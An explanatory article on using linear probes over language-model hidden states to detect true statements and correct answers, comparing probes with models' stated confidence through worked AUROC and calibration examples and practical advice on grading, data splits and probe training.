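# When probes on a language model's hidden states judge truth and correctness better than the model says it can

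## What a probe is and what counts as a model's own judgment

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. While working out an answer, it computes many internal numbers that never appear in the answer. Researchers can train a small classifier on those numbers to estimate whether the answer is right. The simplest such classifier is the linear probe. In many experiments since about 2023, these probes have told true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones, better than the model does when asked.

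In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, which city was the first in the UK to be European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. The right answer is Glasgow. A probe on the same run gave York a 66.5% chance of being right, which is still too high, but less so. Researchers disagree about what such a difference means, partly because they describe imprecisely what the probe measures and what it is compared with.

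### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Each step adds its output to the token's vector. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

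Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 entries. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) count the vectors that enter the first layer as layer 0, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,300 hidden states (33 per token), or about 13.5 million numbers. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number divided by the total. For example, layer 24 of the 40 in Qwen3-14B is at 60%.

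Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. To predict the next token, the model takes that hidden state after the last layer, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. It then appends that token and repeats the process. The model generates all its output this way, including any number it gives for its own confidence.

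### The linear probe

A linear probe takes one hidden state, h, and returns a probability, p:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at z = 0. For example, if a toy hidden state is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and b = 0.1, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the probe returns 0.62.

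A probe on Llama-3.1-8B learns 4,097 numbers, counting the entries of w and the single number b, while the model itself has eight billion. Training chooses w and b so that p is high for hidden states labeled "correct" and low for those labeled "wrong". You can think of w as a direction in the space of hidden states, and of the probe as measuring how far a state lies along it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) calls w the truth direction when the labels are "true" and "false".

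Training a probe leaves the model's weights frozen, so the model produces the same text with or without the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image networks and compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

They also pointed out that each layer can only work on what the previous layer passes to it, so the raw pixels hold at least as much information about the right label as any later layer does. Yet probes improve with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last layer they probed, because the layers rearrange the information until a weighted sum can pick it out. Researchers call something decodable in this sense, meaning that a trained probe can read it from the hidden states. Goel and colleagues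 used only linear probes because a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that match no single direction in the model.

Probing needs access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial systems. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) probes five open models but has to rely on stated confidence alone for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

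### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

People use "truth probe" for two tasks. In one, the researcher supplies a sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "37 + 15 = 52", and the probe judges whether it is true. The label is the same whichever model reads the sentence. In the other, the model writes an answer to a question and the probe judges whether that answer is correct. This label can vary between models and between attempts by the same model. When Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, some questions had both right and wrong answers.

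Probes that do well on prepared true and false statements may not do as well on a model's own answers, because the false items are so different. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a well-known set of true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. Many of its false statements were made by swapping in a random value, which gives sentences like "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" that a language model would hardly ever write. A model's own wrong answers are ones it found likely, so they should be harder to catch. The set also doesn't account for whether the model saw the fact in training, and a model that never saw it has no judgment about it for a probe to detect. With more realistic errors, including ones the models themselves produced, the paper confirmed the earlier results only in part.

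The tasks are less clearly separate when someone asks the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "is this answer correct?" is a question about the world even if the model proposed the answer, and that their models had no way to tell their own tokens from tokens someone else supplied. They distinguish that question from "can I answer this?", which is a question about the model.

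Goel and colleagues planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and trained a probe to detect it. The probe did so almost perfectly, but it was close to useless at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

### What the model outputs, and why a gap is possible

The model's stated judgment is what it outputs about truth or correctness, and researchers collect it in three forms. They can ask for a verdict of "True" or "False". They can ask the same question and record the probability the model gives to the token "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Or they can ask for a stated confidence, a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be right; the prompt Xi and colleagues used asks for a whole number from 1 to 100 next to the answer. The verdict loses the most detail, since a P(True) of 0.51 and one of 0.99 both come out as "True".

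The model computes all three from the last layer, through a step that scores the next token. The appendix to *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that a probe can read the same token at an earlier layer, with everything else about the model unchanged. The probe also has the advantage of being trained on labeled examples. Xi and colleagues trained theirs on about 10,000 graded answers before the comparison began, while the model is given only the question.

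A probe can beat the model's answers even when the information it uses reaches the scores for the next token. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Let the right label Z be 0 or 1, equally often, and suppose the final hidden state holds Z exactly. Let the model's score for label 0 always be 0, and its score for label 1 be Z − 2. The score for label 1 is then −2 or −1, so the model always outputs 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state can recover Z every time, but so can anyone who reads the score for label 1. Beating the model's chosen answer therefore does not show that the information got lost on the way to the output, and a fair comparison has to include the probabilities behind the answer as well as the answer.

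The stated number may also come from something other than the signal an accuracy probe reads. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports Kumaran's finding that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than at predicting whether the answer was right. It also reports Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction of an accuracy probe and the direction behind stated confidence were nearly at right angles. If that holds generally, a hidden state can move far along one direction while barely moving along the other.

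### Scoring six answers

Measuring the gap between a probe and the model's own judgment requires scoring both on the same items. Suppose a model answers six questions and gets three right.

| Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 95 | .90 |
| B | yes | 95 | .70 |
| C | yes | 90 | .60 |
| D | no | 95 | .40 |
| E | no | 90 | .65 |
| F | no | 80 | .20 |

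AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three correct answers (A, B and C) and three wrong ones (D, E and F) make nine pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in every pair except C and E, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. For stated confidence, A and B each beat E and F and tie with D, while C beats F, ties with E and loses to D. That makes 6.5 out of 9, or 0.72.

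AUROC takes no notice of whether the numbers are too high. The mean stated confidence is 91% and the mean probe score 58%, and half of the answers are correct. Calibration error, usually written ECE, captures this. Sort the answers into ten bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), take the distance in each bin between the mean score and the share of correct answers, and average the distances, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

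ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |mean score − share correct|

Five of the answers have stated confidences in the top bin. Their mean confidence is 0.93 and 60% of them are correct, a difference of 0.33. Answer F is the only one in its bin, with a confidence of 0.80, and it is wrong, so the difference is 0.80. The average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 0.41. The same calculation for the probe gives 0.21.

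ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With two wide bins instead of ten, the probe's ECE drops to 0.125, while that of the stated confidence stays at 0.41. Published figures have the same weakness, because Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin and Xi and colleagues use bins of equal width. ECE also varies with sample size. The probe of Xi and colleagues had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers, and between 0.028 and 0.053 on random draws of 500 of them.

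A simple correction can also lower ECE without making the model better at spotting errors. Subtracting 41 points from every stated confidence in the table lowers the model's ECE to 0.13, below the probe's, but leaves its AUROC at 0.72 because the order of the confidences doesn't change. A gap in calibration alone is therefore a weaker finding than a gap in ranking, although Xi and colleagues argue that such corrections fit one set of questions and transfer poorly to others.

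Because the six answers belong to six different questions, a score could rank them well just by recognising which questions are hard. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares this to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard and is often right without watching the student. Within-question AUROC prevents this by comparing correct answers only with incorrect answers to the same question.

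### Four explanations of a gap

If a probe clearly beats the stated judgment on both measures, there are four possible explanations. More than one can be true, since a probe may pick up several things at once.

A model may know something and be unable to report it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by pairing every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and measuring how often a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. External methods may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods may use its hidden states. The paper says a model has hidden knowledge when an internal method beats every external one by more than chance variation, on facts not used to train the probe. It tried three external methods, and a sceptic can always propose another. Planted signals offer a cleaner test because the researcher knows what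 there is to report. In a result that appears in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Ferrara used linear probes to recover information about deliberate interventions even where the models' own reports were unreliable.

Perhaps the model can report what the probe reads, but only after training. Xi and colleagues tested this by replacing the stated confidence in a model's own answers with the probe's score, then training a model of the same family on the result. This explanation would be supported if the new stated confidence matched the share of correct answers on kinds of question absent from the training, and if training on the same answers with the original confidence failed to achieve that. A change inside the model would also support it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a finding that fine-tuning shifts a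 reported feature to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can reach it.

It is also possible that the model never uses the signal, and that the signal is a by-product of other computation with no effect on the output. Testing this requires changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes. If the probe's reading moves from "wrong" to "correct" but the model's answers and confidence stay the same, that supports this explanation. A model that cannot report a signal may still use it, for instance to choose its answer, so the first explanation predicts a different result from the same intervention. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) first analyzes 115,367 reasoning traces to test whether correctness is decodable, then intervenes along the resulting directions in a separate experiment.

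The last possibility is that the probe's training supplied the judgment. With thousands of adjustable weights and thousands of labelled examples, the probe may have learned to sort the items by something that only correlates with correctness. Alain and Bengio saw a harmless version of this in a network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network had received any training, probes on it cut the error from 8% to 2%, because random transformations of the image gave the probes more to work with.

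A probe may be picking up features of the text rather than the model's own judgment. Failing after a small change of wording would suggest this. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the classifier Azaria and Mitchell trained on affirmative statements broke down on negated ones, a result that *Truth is Universal* (2024) takes as a starting point. It would also be suggestive if a classifier that sees only the text did as well as the probe. In Kirin's experiments, a fine-tuned language model reading the same tokens performed about as well as the probe. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), by contrast, a classifier given only word statistics and text lengths did little better than guessing on the outcomes the probes had to predict, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.59.

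## Choosing the test questions and asking the model for its judgment

Before training a probe, a researcher needs items with reliable right/wrong labels and the best judgment the model can give on those items. A mistake in either can create a false gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's stated judgments, or hide a real one.

### Where the items come from

Multiple-choice tests are a convenient source of true and false statements. Kadavath and colleagues took the right option and one random wrong option from each question and asked their models whether each was true, so half of the items were true.

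Random errors tend to be easier to catch than a model's own. Kadavath and colleagues had models of several sizes judge one another's answers, and smaller models' answers were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. So to learn whether a probe catches a model's own errors, a researcher has to collect that model's answers and grade them against a reference.

Sampling several answers to each question makes within-question AUROC possible, but it takes a lot of sampling. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model got all ten right on 963 questions and all ten wrong on 729. Grading 20,000 answers therefore produced only 308 questions with both right and wrong answers, which a within-question comparison needs.

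The balance of right and wrong answers also matters. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash got only nine of 99 trivia questions wrong. Each error therefore accounts for a ninth of the AUROC, so one wrong answer with a misleadingly high score can lower it by up to 0.11.

Kale chose questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the set. This makes the AUROC more stable but can distort calibration. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. If the researcher drops right answers at random until half of the remaining answers are wrong, the stated confidence becomes 40 points too high. The probe avoids this problem because it learns the new share of right answers from its training labels. A calibration gap on a rebalanced set may therefore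 come partly from the rebalancing.

### Grading errors

Meyer and colleagues first compared each answer with the list of accepted answers that comes with TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions. By this count, DeepSeek answered 86 of 100 questions correctly and Claude answered 88. They then read every answer marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's 14 and three of Claude's 12 were correct. In one case the only difference was between "Hazell" and "James Hazell". In another, the accepted answer for the tennis player Jimmy Connors's number of Grand Slam titles was ten, but the model had correctly answered eight. They also removed a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. On the remaining 99 questions, accuracy was 90.9% for DeepSeek and 91.9% for Claude. The paper describes no such check on answers marked right, so some wrong answers that matched the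 list may still be counted as correct.

A language model judge can do worse. In the same study, DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people, and Claude checked them against each person's Wikipedia article. Claude marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and overturned 15 of Claude's judgments.

An automatic grader's overall agreement with a human can hide errors concentrated in one kind of question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, audited 200 automatic grades and agreed with 195. All five mistakes came from the program that compares mathematical expressions, which rejected correct answers because of their formatting and agreed with the human audit only 90% of the time.

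One wrong grade can reverse the result of a small comparison. On the six answers scored earlier, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72. The grader marked answer D wrong. Its stated confidence was 95 and its probe score was 0.40. If D was right, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.75 (6 of 8 pairs) and that of the stated confidence rises to 0.94 (7.5 of 8).

Systematic grading mistakes are a bigger problem than random ones because the probe is trained on grades that contain the same mistakes. If a grader rejects correct answers in a certain format, the probe can learn to label that format incorrect, which raises its score on the test set. The model wasn't trained on the grades, so the same mistakes lower its score.

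### Keeping each question on one side of the split

If the researcher has ten answers to a question, all ten belong either in the probe's training set or in its test set. Otherwise the probe can identify a question from training and repeat its usual grade without learning anything about the particular answer. That shortcut would work very well in Cacioli's data, where all ten answers got the same grade for 85% of the questions.

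Kirin splits the questions into groups and trains several probes, leaving a different group out each time. Each answer then gets its score from a probe that was not trained on that question, so every answer can serve as a test item. Answers to the same question are not independent evidence, so Xi and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by resampling whole questions at random and recomputing the result.

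Ghosh and colleagues split their questions 60/20/20 into training, calibration and test sets. The calibration set lets a researcher make choices, such as which layer to use, without looking at the test questions. It also leaves less data for training and testing. They had 500 questions for each combination of model and question set, so they tested on 100.

### P(True) and P(IK)

The P(True) prompt from Kadavath and colleagues gives the model a question and a proposed answer, lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the letter the model has to choose. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly with no training beyond predicting text.

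Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's P(True) noticeably separated its right answers from its wrong ones but was typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though more for short answers than for code or worked solutions to math problems. If a researcher compares a probe's ECE with that of P(True) from a prompt without examples, the missing examples may account for part of the gap.

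Kadavath and colleagues drew their examples from the test sets. In a comparison with a probe, the examples should come from the probe's training questions, so that neither method gets help from the test set.

They also trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". They added an extra output that computes a single number from the question's last token, and trained it together with the rest of the model. The 52-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. After training on trivia alone, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on guessing the missing last word of a passage.

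P(IK) is useful mainly as a reference for how well a model can predict its own success after training on the same kind of labels as a probe. It needs a large set of graded answers, and its training changes the model's weights. It is neither a stated judgment nor a probe in the sense used here.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of text. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on those that only B did. Model B's average was 41% on the first set and 48% on the second. Each model gave higher values to the questions that only it answered correctly, but the differences were only five and seven points, so much of P(IK) may reflect difficulty that the two models share.

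### Numbers, words and bets

Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about the same questions in three ways. The models gave a whole number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or chose whether to answer or pass. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero.

If all three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions similarly. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance for each pair of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They found 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and passing, and 0.247 between labels and passing.

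The models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numeric ratings, but passed on 26.8% of those questions. Under this scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so passing is inconsistent with a rating of 90. Because so many ratings are near 100, they barely rank the questions, which probably explains some of the low correlations with the other formats. The models are also small and come from one family.

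In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well. The confidence that DeepSeek gave with its answers had an AUROC of 0.956, and Claude's had 0.937. Asking in a second call for the probability that the answer was true gave 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Claude, so neither method was better for both models. The paper calls this second number P(True), but it is also a stated confidence, because the researchers had no access to token probabilities.

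They then kept each answer fixed and asked again with two prompts that should be equivalent. One asked for the probability that the answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from one. Confidence changed by an average of 0.04 to 0.08, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. DeepSeek's AUROC rose to 0.944 with the first prompt, while Claude's fell from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 with the two prompts. These differences are uncertain because each model made so few errors, but they are as large as some of the advantages that researchers attribute to a probe.

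Kale found that confidence was usually better calibrated and more predictive when the model gave it after answering than before.

### Chat format and whose answer it is

Most people use models that have gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also use a chat template, which labels each part of the text as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of instruction tuning and the chat template in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

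The researchers started with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and adding the chat template raised ECE by another 2.7. When they asked for P(True) instead, the template worsened calibration in three of the six models and improved it in the other three, so the template's effect depends on how the researcher asks for the model's confidence.

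They then tested whether it matters who seems to have given the answer. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. The average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| How the researchers asked, on MMLU | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
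|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The effect varied widely between models. With percentages it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and under two points for Llama 3.1 70B.

On MMLU, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the experiment measures the effect of where an answer appears rather than who wrote it. The wording also differed slightly, with one percentage prompt asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". But the pattern also held on open-ended questions, where average confidence was 7.5 to 19.6 points higher for answers in the assistant's message.

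Asking a model "how confident are you?" right after it answers is therefore likely to inflate both its confidence and any calibration gap between the model and a probe. Moving the answer into the user's message is a simple change that lowered ECE in every model. The models were still overconfident after this change, since their confidence in a question's four options should add up to 100% but added up to between 135% and 243%. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the change also improves ranking.

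### When the stated judgment carries little information

A model's stated confidence can be too high in only part of its range. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 0.5. Above that, answers it rated 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and answers it rated 0.75 were right only 44% of the time.

A model's stated confidence can bunch so tightly near 100 that it barely ranks the answers. In Cacioli's test, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, although only 57% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, against 0.805 for the main probe. A simple measure of how spread out the model's first-token probabilities were reached 0.701 without any training, so reading those probabilities instead of asking for a number closes more than half of the gap.

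Some models state almost only two levels of confidence. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B answered almost entirely with "certain" or "no idea" when Ghosh and colleagues offered it five labels. After Cacioli trained his model to state its confidence better, it gave 5% to 494 of 1,000 answers and 95% to 498. Two values can still separate right from wrong answers, and the model's AUROC rose to 0.774, but they can't rank answers that were given the same value.

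Stated confidence can also be missing or unreadable. A control model in the same study, which Cacioli had trained on shuffled confidence values, gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 multiple-choice questions. Ghosh and colleagues had usable stated confidence for 1,166 test questions and probe scores for 2,400. Using all the available data for each method would mean scoring them on different sets of questions, so they also compared the methods on the 842 questions where every signal was available.

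A good ECE doesn't rule out these problems. On those 842 questions, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 after the researchers recalibrated it, about half that of agreement among ten sampled answers (0.068). Yet agreement among the samples separated right from wrong answers much better. The recalibrated confidence mostly stayed near 28%, the overall share of right answers, which keeps ECE low but does little to show which answers are right.

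Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' data contain a clear example, the base version of Gemma 3 4B. Its ECE for P(True) was excellent, at 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.1882. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Since one of the four options is right, always answering 25% would score 0.1875, slightly better than Gemma.

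### Asking the question can change the hidden state

A probe can read the model's hidden state before or after the researcher asks for a rating, and the two readings may differ a lot. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this with eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their probes measured affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) rather than correctness. In 100 ten-turn conversations per model, the researchers asked the model after each reply to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. They left each question and rating out of the rest of the conversation.

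The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after the user's ordinary next message. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as much. Where the probe and the rating were clearly related, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in the rating when it read the state after the question, and 2.0% when it read the reply before the question.

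The readings also changed order, which can harm a probe's ranking, whereas a uniform shift wouldn't. The median correlation between readings at the start of consecutive replies was 0.50, but it fell to 0.12 when the rating question came between them.

This study did not show that questions about correctness have the same effect, and it used only one question wording for each state. Still, the result bears on where a probe for correctness should read. Kale's probes read the hidden state at the last token of the confidence prompt, from which the model starts its rating. This makes the comparison with the rating fair, but it can't show that the signal was there before the question. To find out, a researcher has to record the answer's hidden states in a run without the question and ask for the rating in a separate run.

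### A checklist for a fair baseline

- Read a sample of the grades by hand, including answers marked right, and report agreement for each type of question.
- Keep all answers to a question on one side of the split, and take any examples for the prompt from the training side.
- Try P(True) with examples, a numeric confidence and at least one rewording. Pick the best on the calibration questions, then run it once on the test questions.
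- Ask after the answer, and try placing the answer in the user's message.
- Plot the stated values before computing anything. If they pile up at one or two values, also score the probabilities behind the answer.
- Compare the probe and the model on the same items, and report how many had no readable confidence.
- Give AUROC alongside ECE, and the share of right answers alongside both.
- Record whether the probe reads the hidden state before or after the request for a rating.

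## Training the probe

Fitting a probe takes very little computation once the hidden states are saved. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about 160 hours of GPU time, most of it to run six open models and save their hidden states. Fitting a probe to 10,000 saved states took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. A researcher can therefore try several ways of finding the direction and compare the results of reading the hidden states at different tokens.

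### The procedure step by step

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes every step of a small experiment. It tested whether a probe can predict, before a model writes any code, that the code will work.

1. Run the model and grade its answers. Qwen3-4B wrote a program for each of 444 coding tasks, and 178 of the programs passed their unit tests, which check automatically whether a program gives the right outputs.
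2. Save the hidden states. Di Cicco ran the model on each prompt alone and saved the last token's hidden state, a list of 2,560 numbers, after each of the layers from 29 to 36, the last.
3. Split the tasks at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
4. Standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training tasks only. Without this step, an entry with large values would need only a small weight and would escape most of the penalty on large weights described below.
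5. Compress the entries, if there are many more of them than examples. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the states vary most, and Di Cicco kept enough of them to cover 95% of the variance. The 355 training tasks can vary along at most 354 directions, so this removes most of the 2,560 dimensions.
6. Fit the probe for each combination of settings, here the layer and the strength of the penalty. Di Cicco divided the training tasks into five parts, fitted on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as validation data.
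7. Refit the probe on all the training tasks with the best settings, and score the test tasks once.

Di Cicco repeated steps 3 to 7 with 50 random splits and got a mean AUROC of 0.881, with an interval of ±0.008. That interval shows only how much the mean depends on the choice of splits. All 50 splits use the same 444 tasks, so a new set of tasks could change the result by more.

Choosing the layer on the test questions favours layers that score well on them by chance. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the highest AUROC across layers without using a separate set of questions to choose the layer, so its figures are probably a little too high.

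Probe settings may also need to be chosen again when the answers are produced differently. For a later stage of their work, Xi and colleagues sampled more varied answers by raising the temperature, which makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. They then chose the probe again using validation answers sampled the same way. The best settings stayed the same for Qwen3-14B, but for Ministral 3 8B the best layer to read changed from 20 to 24.

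### The difference of the class means

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the hidden states of the correct answers, average those of the wrong answers, and subtract:

w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

The score of a new hidden state h is its distance along w from the midpoint of the two averages, μ:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this formula. Marks and Tegmark had used the same kind of direction in 2023 to classify statements and to change what models output.

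Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and a model had answered six questions:

| Answer | Hidden state | Mean-difference score | Second entry minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | (1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| correct | (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| correct | (5, 6) | 3 | 1 |
| wrong | (1, 0) | −3 | −1 |
| wrong | (3, 2) | −1 | −1 |
| wrong | (5, 4) | 1 | −1 |

The correct answers average (3, 4) and the wrong ones (3, 2). The direction is their difference, (0, 2), and the midpoint is (3, 3), so the score is the second entry minus 3. Its AUROC on these answers is 7/9, or about 0.78.

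The mean difference ignores the first entry because its average is 3 in both groups. But the two entries rise and fall together for some reason unrelated to correctness, perhaps the length of the question. Weights of (−1, 1) subtract the first entry from the second, which cancels this shared variation and separates the two groups perfectly.

The mean difference needs few examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results with 160 graded questions, and 2,560 were enough to match a probe trained on all 48,540.

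A plain mean difference also includes anything that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* removes this by first subtracting the average hidden state of all attempts at a problem from the hidden state of each attempt, so the direction can reflect only differences between attempts at the same problem. The study uses diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right, but the same step works for any model that has made several attempts at each question.

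### Regularised logistic regression

Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together. It looks for the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + ‖w‖² / (2C)

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probe's probability. The sum is large when the probe is confidently mistaken. A wrong answer with p = 0.9 adds 2.30 to it, and one with p = 0.6 adds 0.92. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger.

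On the six answers above, a weak penalty gives weights close to a multiple of (−1, 1). With weights of exactly (−1, 1) and b = 0, every correct answer gets a probability of 0.73 and every wrong one 0.27. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where their direction is almost exactly the mean difference. So C controls how far the probe can move away from the mean difference to use relations between entries.

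Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and if the penalty is too weak, the probe will fit chance relations in the training set. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, strengthened the penalty by lowering C from 1 to 0.001, which raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 on three instruction-tuned models. Di Cicco's procedure also selected 0.001 most often. That was the smallest value tried, so an even stronger penalty might have worked better.

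### What more complex probes add

Researchers have also built probes from neural networks, from attention across layers and from small groups of directions. Lee and colleagues compared many of these with logistic regression on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three public datasets. The researchers supplied the factual and hallucinated responses, and the probes read the last token. These are the average AUROCs over the nine combinations:

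| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Mean difference, corrected for how entries vary together | 0.920 |
| Neural network with two layers, from earlier work | 0.919 |
| Attention across layers | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty, best layer | 0.952 |
| Average of five logistic regressions on different layers | 0.954 |

The correction in the second row, linear discriminant analysis, uses the direction Σ⁻¹(μ_correct − μ_wrong), where Σ records how much each entry varies within a group and how each pair of entries varies together. In the toy example all four numbers in Σ are 8/3, so it has no inverse. Adding 1/3 to the two numbers on its diagonal makes it invertible, and the direction becomes (−8, 9), which separates the answers perfectly. With 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand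 examples. Shrinkage, the method in the table, makes the same kind of adjustment to the diagonal.

This correction closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating Σ. Their best evidence is that a neural network with 256 hidden units, trained on the same layer as the logistic regression, had an AUROC within 0.002 of the logistic regression's in every combination. None of the 12 other designs they built beat logistic regression either.

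They also removed the mean-difference direction from the hidden states, and detection fell to 0.499. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear probe has to fail after that step. Once the two groups have the same average, logistic regression cannot lower its training loss by giving any entry a nonzero weight. In the toy example, removing the direction (0, 2) leaves both groups with first entries of 1, 3 and 5 and second entries of 0, so a probe can no longer tell them apart, even though the best direction for separating them was (−1, 1).

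The finding may not extend to answers that a model writes itself. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probing reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied responses, but the mean-difference direction computed from those responses scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which neural networks beat linear probes at judging free-form text token by token. A small neural network is therefore still worth trying alongside the linear probe for a model's own answers.

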